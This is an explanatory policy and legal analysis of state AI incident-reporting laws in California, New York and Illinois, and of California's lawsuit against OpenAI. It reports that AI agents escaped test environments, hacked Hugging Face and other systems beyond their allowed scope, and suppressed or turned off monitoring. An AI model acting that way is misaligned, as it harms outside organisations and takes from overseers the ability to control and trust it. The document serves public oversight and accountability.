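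The order did not change any company's duties. It did not yet require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It did speed up work on two laws Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organizations, which check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The agency must publish its application rules for verifiers by May 1, 2027, and complete the first stage of the registry by December 1, 2027. According to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom also raised the possibility of a special session of the legislature. He had not called one by early December.

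### The November report

The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former technology executive who was the first White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The agency recommended covering more kinds of incident and cutting the reporting deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. It also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, since SB 53 now protects only employees with certain safety responsibilities. This might bring in as much information as the shorter deadline, because an engineer who disagrees with a company's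 decision that an incident does not qualify can tell the attorney general.

The agency recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency if the company refuses to act. Large developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes powers to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

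Outside testing would become mandatory throughout a model's training, development and release. The state would license testers and could revoke the licenses of those that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning testers to companies, which now choose and hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in was useful, but it happened because OpenAI allowed it.

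Nearly all of this needs new legislation.

| Proposal | What the state can do now | What needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Wider reporting | Invite voluntary reports through the portal, and publish examples of events it wants to hear about | A new definition, the 48-hour deadline, and penalties for ignoring either |
| Emergency shutdown | Ask the company, or go to court | A clear power to order a shutdown, and a duty on companies to be ready for one |
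| Outside testing | Approve verifiers under SB 813 and list auditors under AB 1405 | A duty on companies to use them, and state assignment of testers |

Cal OES cannot fix the definition by regulation, because SB 53 lets it write rules only on recognizing equivalent federal standards. The governor might have more power to order shutdowns than the table suggests. The California Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, and during one the governor can take over private property if the state pays for it. It is unclear whether that power covers an order to switch off an AI model, and a governor would not want to argue the question for the first time while an agent was out of control.

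Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates support Newsom's recommendations. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. A bill that Becerra signs in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless it is an urgency bill, which would take effect at once but needs two-thirds of each house. Without an urgency bill, the current definition will probably stay in force for another year.

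Federal reporting could also replace part of California's system. Hoefer writes that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as California's, which companies can then follow instead. That standard does not have to require that reports be sent to California. If Cal OES designates one without securing copies of the reports, the state could lose its own source of notice.

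### Too many reports, and who would read them

Wider reporting could bring the state more reports than it can handle, because companies run many agents and those agents often try things their developers did not intend. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent sessions a day, and one session in a million breaks a limit in a way the law covers. The state would receive ten reports a day. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would receive 1,000 a day.

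The definition of a reportable incident can largely control how many reports come in. If companies had to report only when an agent entered someone else's computer system without permission or disabled the developer's own monitoring, the total would probably be small. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and an office could read dozens of reports a year carefully.

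GovAI goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Aviation offers some support for this. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes that did not end in a crash, and it now receives around 100,000 a year. Pilots file them partly because the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. But that system is voluntary, and a mandatory one gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer. To address this, GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. It would also specify which data developers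 have to preserve, so that a company could not escape scrutiny by keeping no records.

Cal-CSIC's staff know cyberattacks well, but judging whether an agent deceived its developer takes different expertise. Few people have it, and AI companies pay far more than the state does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the sorting of incident reports as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Both the state and AI companies have since hired people who worked on the report. Michael Chen, a contributor, joined Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, who also helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has gone to OpenAI.

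Even with better staff, the state would have only the developer's short statement to read. It could learn more from a few thorough investigations than from many brief reports, and GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

### Secrecy

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions that reach legislators and the governor may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

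Some secrecy is justified, because a report might describe a weakness that the victim has not fixed yet, and companies will write more frankly if a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer can't read the result. But secrecy can also keep other companies from learning of problems they share. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face break-in became public, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. If OpenAI had reported the break-in only through the portal, other companies might not have looked for them. Publicity also gave state officials a reason to re-examine a law that was less than a year old.

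The annual summary won't make up for this. The first one could leave out the break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, because it fell below the reporting threshold. The summary would be more useful if it also described events that Cal OES had judged not reportable, with the names removed. Companies could then see where the threshold is, and legislators could see whether it is in the right place. Security details could be published after a separate delay, perhaps 90 days, to give victims time to fix the weakness.

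Until the law changes, companies will keep making most of the decisions about reporting. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that developers now choose how, when and what to report after a breakout. Even under SB 53, the developer judges first whether an event qualifies, and the state may never learn of events the developer decides don't.

### Where a shutdown order would reach

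A shutdown power would probably have made no difference in July. The agency designed it for companies that refuse to act, and there is no public sign that OpenAI refused to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. The state could also use the power only if it learned of an emergency in time, which depends on the reporting rules. A 48-hour deadline is much better than 15 days, but an agent could do most of its damage before the state received the report.

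If a company did refuse, California would be better placed than any other state, because an order would bind the company's managers in San Francisco even if the model ran in a data center in Texas. The harder legal question is whether one state may turn off a service that people everywhere use. The Supreme Court gave states some latitude in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even pigs raised elsewhere. But that law covered only sales inside California. A shutdown limited to Californians would be easier to defend, but it would do little to stop an agent from attacking a hospital in Ohio, or from attacking one in Fresno through a server abroad. California also could not switch off a model that the federal government was running for its own use.

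Shutting down a model can also hurt hospitals, businesses and the state's cyber defenders if they depend on it, and a governor could be tempted to use the power to retaliate against a company. A short time limit and a judge's review within days would reduce both dangers. Companies could also prepare a narrower response, such as stopping one group of agents or cutting off their internet access while the rest of the service keeps running.

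An order could not stop a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang write that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. If a worm like that got into a California county's network, Cal-CSIC would have the same role as in any cyberattack, warning other public bodies and helping the county disconnect its machines.

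## California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

After California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, the state needed another way to hold OpenAI responsible. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law, which dates to the 1930s, and public nuisance statutes from 1872. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC's view that this appears to be the first state suit over the attack. Iowa's October suit over ChatGPT had already included a count about OpenAI's agent testing, but California's suit seems to be the first devoted to the break-in and similar incidents.

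### From subpoena to lawsuit

In August, a coalition of 15 other states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. He served an investigative subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

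The subpoena arrived while OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, and it ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had handed over only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents in general terms, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Large companies often take months to produce documents and argue over every request, so 47 days is not long. But if OpenAI could count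 its incidents, as Bonta alleges, it presumably had some kind of list to hand over.

### What is known and what is alleged

There is little doubt about the basic facts. OpenAI itself announced the hack on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's count of the agents involved matches METR's. The state also says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions.

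California and OpenAI dispute what the company knew before the break-in. California alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. An earlier suit by a public interest law nonprofit went further, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. That account helps the company against the charge that it knowingly endangered the public, but hurts it on the charge that it had promised the public constant oversight of its tests.

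California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's replies quoted in the news neither confirm nor dispute the number. Nobody has published a list of the incidents or a definition of "lost control", so they could include anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one in July. Until a court sees such a list, the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the tests were, but if accurate, it would still show that the problem was not new to the company.

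The Associated Press also reports that Bonta cites two disclosures by OpenAI. In October the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures may be the state's best evidence that the danger continues, because they come from the company and came after the safeguards it says it added after July.

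### What the state has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of the three. A judge will decide these claims, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury under this law, even when the government seeks penalties.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so the state has to name one. Hacking statutes are an awkward fit because they generally punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says it did not know. SB 53 might fit better than the dispute over its reporting rule suggests, because it also requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. California alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages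 severe risks. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but the state could still base its claim on the duty to follow the framework. A public nuisance is also unlawful, so proving nuisance could prove this claim too.

California courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy the legislature has written into law. Under the weighing test, OpenAI has a good argument against the state's complaint that it "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards during experiments. A developer has to remove the safeguards to learn how well a model can hack, and safety researchers want companies to run such tests before release. The state's argument about containment is stronger, because the hacking test could serve its purpose without a path to the open internet.

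A statement is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive or that anyone relied on what it said. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state could check a specific promise of continuous monitoring against the company's logs. OpenAI will probably describe broader assurances as goals, as it can in the chatbot suits. It may also argue that ordinary ChatGPT customers didn't read or care about its testing arrangements.

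A public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. California courts have been more open to such claims than Oklahoma's. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was poisonous, and the companies later agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 a trial judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers because local governments had not proved that the companies' marketing caused the crisis.

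The Florida Attorney General also pleads nuisance against OpenAI, but over a chatbot that millions of people chose to use. California does not have to argue over what users did with the product, because OpenAI built the models and ran the test. If a judge agrees that the agents' escape was foreseeable, their independence is unlikely to help the company much. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

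The small number of organizations harmed so far weakens the nuisance claim. A typical nuisance, such as a polluted stream or a blocked road, affects people in a particular place. Bonta instead argues that the tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. Courts can order someone to remove a danger before it hurts the public, but they usually want proof that the harm is probable. OpenAI will say that its new safeguards have made a repeat unlikely.

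### What $2,500 per violation could mean

California wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates, an end to the alleged nuisance, and the profits from the practices it calls illegal. It also wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to restore money that people and organizations lost.

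The Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as one violation, so the judge decides how to count them. The table applies the maximum penalty per violation under several possible ways of counting. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a million Californians saw a misleading statement about safety.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
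|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

California judges have often counted violations by the number of victims or misleading communications. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a surgical mesh case, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, or $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of misleading marketing communications. That method favors the state's deception claim. Counting each command an agent sent as a violation would be new, and a judge could easily treat all 17,600 commands as parts of one event.

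The judge must also consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford, and can set the penalty far below the maximum. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for one violation by a large developer, which equals the maximum penalty for 400 violations under the older law. Hugging Face would receive none of any penalties the state wins. Half the money would go to San Francisco, where the case is being heard, and half to the state, to pay for consumer protection work.

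Profits are harder to calculate because an experimental model in a test has no customers. The state would need to show what OpenAI gained by testing cheaply or quickly, perhaps the money it saved on monitoring it allegedly left out.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for finding and disclosing such incidents. He told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found.

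The list is a serious answer to the charge of secrecy, and few companies would have let METR publish findings like those. But the list covers the months after the attack, and most of California's case is about the months before it. Hugging Face, the victim, notified OpenAI.

OpenAI is right that it is not the only company with this problem, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported break-ins by their models. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued all four companies and SpaceX under the same law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But a state may generally sue one company without suing its competitors, and 700 agents attacking together is a reasonable place to start. Other labs' practices will matter more to the unfairness claim. If they all test their models in similar ways, a judge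 may hesitate to call OpenAI's way unfair, even though a practice can be careless when the whole industry follows it.

### Tests that never reached a customer

The coalition's Pennsylvania announcement said that OpenAI had "released" the model. California describes experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. This makes the case harder, because OpenAI can argue that research is not a business practice.

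That argument will probably fail. The Unfair Competition Law protects more than customers. California prosecutors have used it against retailers that mishandled hazardous waste, even though the mishandling didn't harm the retailers' customers. OpenAI also tests models to sell access to them, and it advertises its safety work. A university laboratory that ran the same test and sold nothing would have a much better defense.

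### Who was hurt

No consumer is known to have lost money because of the break-in. Private plaintiffs, including the nonprofits, must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but Attorney General Bonta does not have to meet that requirement. He still has to persuade a judge that the harm justifies a strong order. Restitution under this law normally returns money that the defendant took, and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face, which would probably have to bring its own case to recover what it spent on the cleanup.

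The nonprofits' complaint lists other targets, several of them public bodies. AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. News coverage cited by the nonprofits attributes the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents to Anthropic's models rather than OpenAI's. None of these incidents is as serious as a hospital shutdown, but a false police report takes up detectives' time, and the city has no simple way to bill anyone for it.

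### Whether a judge can supervise model testing

OpenAI can ask the court to abstain. California judges sometimes decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law that would make them regulators of a complicated industry, and the legislature is about to consider the governor's proposals for regulating the AI industry. An order must also be clear enough for the company to know when it is violating it, and an order to "test safely" would not be.

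Even an order to monitor agents continuously would have to define monitoring. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch their test models, or on written instructions to the models, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If agents can turn off the monitoring, a company could comply with the order and still miss the next escape.

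A judge could avoid most of this by ordering results and leaving the methods to OpenAI. The order could require a test environment with no route to the internet, an outside inspection before each major cyber test, logs that agents can't alter, and notice to the attorney general within two days of an escape. Courts already use outside monitors to check on polluters and police departments. A monitor with the right skills would be hard to find. The monitor would also need permission to ask the judge to update the order as the models changed, since an order written for the models of 2026 could be out of date before the appeals ended.

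### What the suit adds, and what it may cost

The suit's most immediate benefit is that the state's lawyers can now question OpenAI's engineers under oath and demand the agents' logs and written reasoning, and a judge can punish the company for withholding them. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena without suing, which might have been quicker, but that would not have put OpenAI's testing before a judge. The evidence may take months to arrive, and a confidentiality order could keep much of it from the public and from other victims. The state could ask for an exception that lets it warn any public body named in the logs.

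The prospect of an outside monitor and of engineers testifying is a stronger deterrent than the penalty, because a few million dollars would mean little to a company that could be worth $1 trillion. An order would bind only OpenAI, but its rivals would read it closely.

The lawsuit could lead companies to disclose less. Much of the state's most precise evidence comes from OpenAI's own research, what the company allegedly told investigators, and METR's report, which OpenAI allowed. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it should not commission such a report or count its incidents. California's evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, but they do not protect a candid account of what went wrong.

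There is no evidence yet that the suit has made companies stop disclosing incidents, and staying silent is also risky for them because a victim may discover the attack first. Bonta could make the suit less likely to discourage disclosure by saying publicly that his office will seek lower penalties from companies that report incidents early and answer questions fully. His allegation that OpenAI withheld information would be consistent with that policy.

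Companies may also promise less, since a developer that never claims to monitor its tests can't easily mislead anyone about them. The safety framework that SB 53 requires limits this only a little, because a cautious lawyer could keep the framework vague.

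## New York's RAISE Act and its incident reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to a financial regulator instead of an emergency office. But New York's definition of an incident uses almost the same words as California's, which California officials read as excluding the Hugging Face break-in.

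### How the law changed after it passed

Much of what lawyers wrote about RAISE in 2025 is out of date. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the first version, under which incident reports went to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. That version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request.

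Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for "large" developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

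The state published the current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), on April 3. Public.Law's copy of one section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), showed no later change when checked on November 10.

### Who must report, and how fast

The law sets the same computing threshold for frontier developers as California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. Frontier developers of every size have to report incidents, though Newsday's September story on the law mentions only large ones.

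The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second test, a company could delay the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Because the tests are joined by "or", a lawyer might argue that the company can use the later one, but that reading would make the second test nearly pointless.

New York copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to people and its short list of what a report must contain. Developers may amend a report later, so they do not have to finish their investigation within three days.

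Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and give the state three named contacts who will answer questions from the receiving office or other government bodies. This could tell state security chiefs whom to call in an AI attack, which they would not otherwise know. However, the law does not require the contacts to be available at night, and the state will not publish their details, so a county would have to get them from the office.

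### The office that will receive the reports

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. In September, the office hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

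DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state does not appear to have published a staff total, a budget, final rules or an incident form. The law requires the office to create a way for developers and the public to report incidents, so some kind of form should be ready by January 1. Large developers will pay for the office in proportional shares, which should make its funding steadier than a grant. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation.

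Attorney General Letitia James, who will enforce most of the law, announced a separate AI unit on November 17. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and James said hiring was under way. In September her office publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous or illegal AI development. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* points out that RAISE, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections of its own. New York's general labor law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, so it may cover some of these tech workers.

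| | New York, RAISE Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four, in nearly the same words |
| Deadline | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services; imminent dangers go to a suitable authority | Cal OES, through Cal-CSIC's portal; imminent dangers go to a suitable authority |
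| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies | Exempt from the public records law; officials may share reports with the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |
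| Public reporting | Yearly anonymized summary to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028; public list of registered large developers | Yearly anonymized summary to the governor and legislature from January 2027 |

New York's yearly report can also include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe near misses that did not meet the definition, which would show legislators what the law leaves out.

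### Whether the break-in would have counted

The break-in did too little harm to meet three of New York's four definitions of an incident. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The fourth definition covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

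Whether a developer must report the break-in would therefore depend on the same arguable wording as in California. New York's officials do not have to follow California's reading, and DIGIT could issue guidance that a coordinated attack on an outside company is evidence of greater risk. Without such guidance, a developer would probably rely on California's conclusion and not report the break-in.

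Another problem is that the act, in the New York State Senate's text, covers only models with a connection to the state. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment either. New York could argue that the model was "operating" in the state if its agents ran commands on computers there. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, but its servers may be elsewhere, and OpenAI could answer that a model operates where the computers running it are. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI employees in New York had helped develop the model.

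The 2025 version of the act would have given the state a much better argument. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, which fits the old wording on autonomous behavior. The state would still have had to show a risk of critical harm. The amendments removed the wording on autonomous behavior less than four months before the break-in.

If the act applies to the model, James could also sue a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, as Bonta might under SB 53. The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. James would first have to learn of the incident some other way.

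### Illinois and the bills in other states

Illinois is the only other state that has clearly enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers have 72 hours to report an incident to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

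The Illinois General Assembly largely copied the existing definition, including the requirement that a theft of model weights result in death or bodily injury. A break-in like July's would probably pose the same difficulty in Illinois.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. Starting in 2028, an independent auditor must check whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the same two offices. Penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

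Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, which covers frontier models among many other subjects, and Governor Ned Lamont planned to sign it, LexBlog reports. LexBlog's summary does not mention incident reports, so the bill may not designate anyone to receive them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* names Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S 2630 as frontier bills with similar aims, and the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* also lists Nebraska's LB 1083. The Michigan, Massachusetts and Nebraska bills do not appear to have become law by early December.

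### A financial regulator or an emergency office

DFS has experience with companies that are reluctant to report problems. Since 2017 it has required the banks and insurers it licenses to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly over weak cybersecurity. Jones Walker, a law firm, describes DFS's cyber enforcement as aggressive. DFS can also use what it learns about AI models to protect the companies it supervises. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that DFS has told them the launch of a powerful model may be a reason to update their risk assessments.

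But DFS has power over banks because it can inspect their books and revoke their licenses, and RAISE gives it neither power over AI developers. Developers must register, but the office has no stated authority to refuse or cancel a registration. If a developer fails to register, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties for failing to report an incident.

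DIGIT's most useful power is probably its authority to write rules. It can consider requiring more information after an incident, perhaps including a follow-up report with the agents' logs. Cal OES, by contrast, can write rules only on equivalent federal standards. A regulator is well suited to this work, since someone has to read the follow-up report and notice what the company left out. However, DFS may be too gentle. Its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the new office's goal was to support responsible adoption rather than slow technological progress, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

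An emergency office is better placed to act during an incident. New York's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services runs a watch center day and night, and its staff already know the county emergency managers they would have to warn. RAISE doesn't require DIGIT to have anyone reading reports on weekends. If a developer filed a report on a Friday night about an agent that was still breaking into computers, DIGIT might not read it until Monday.

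The 24-hour rule reduces this danger only when somebody's life or health is at imminent risk, so it would not apply to an AI agent copying a county's tax records. DIGIT could fix most of the problem without a new law, because it is allowed to share reports with other government bodies. It could automatically forward each report to the watch center and to the state's Joint Security Operations Center, which monitors local networks for cyberattacks.

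Illinois's arrangement is more sensible on paper because one office can warn people while the other investigates the company, and neither has to wait for the other to forward the report. Illinois's emergency agency, like DIGIT and Cal OES, will still need staff who understand AI models.

### One incident, several reports

From January, a company could have to report a single incident to four offices in three states. If it recognized an incident at noon on Monday, January 4, it would have to notify New York and both Illinois offices by noon on Thursday, and California by January 19. New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a report to California would not fulfill them.

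Companies and their advocates have complained for years about a patchwork of state AI laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, argues that rules for the biggest models also affect the small companies that build on them. But those startups will not have to file incident reports, and the frontier laws are unusually consistent with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier state efforts, endorsed the Illinois bill for much the same reason.

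Sending a short statement to four offices takes little work for a company with $500 million in revenue. The work would increase if the states interpreted the definition differently, or if each opened its own investigation and asked for the same logs in different formats.

Narayan suggests that New York could, without new legislation, pass confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already share, so that one report could serve several states. This would help the states more than the companies. An emergency office in a state with no frontier AI law could learn of an incident it would otherwise never hear about, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois would each still require developers to file.

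The three states would probably each have to amend their laws to accept one another's reports, because those laws currently recognize only equivalent federal rules as a substitute. Illinois must list the federal rules that qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York has the best version of this provision, because a developer that reports to the federal government must send DIGIT a copy at the same time. Until legislators act, the three states could agree on a common form and ask companies to send it to all of them by the earliest deadline.

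Sharing reports has risks too. New York's confidentiality rule does not control how another state's public records law treats a copy of a report, and a shared database of unfixed weaknesses would attract hackers. With a single filing office, one state's mistake could also affect all the others. If developers had needed to report only to California in July, that state's narrow reading of the definition would have kept the break-in out of New York's and Illinois's files as well.

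## Colorado's AI Act and the fight over federal preemption

Congress could replace the overlapping reporting requirements in California, New York and Illinois with one national rule. Depending on its wording, that law could also stop states from receiving those reports, or from using most of the other powers they have used against AI companies. Since 2025, the White House and members of both parties in Congress have been trying to override state AI laws through bills, lawsuits and threats to funding. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. During this fight, Colorado repealed the most ambitious AI law any state had passed.

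### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law. The displacement is called preemption, and courts recognize three forms of it.

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, and lawyers argue over the wording. Conflict preemption needs no such clause and applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. If a federal law required developers to keep incident reports secret and a state required them to publish the same reports, the state's rule would be preempted. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for state rules, even those that agree with the federal ones. Courts treat radiation safety at nuclear power plants this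 way, but they have no basis for doing so with AI, which Congress has barely regulated.

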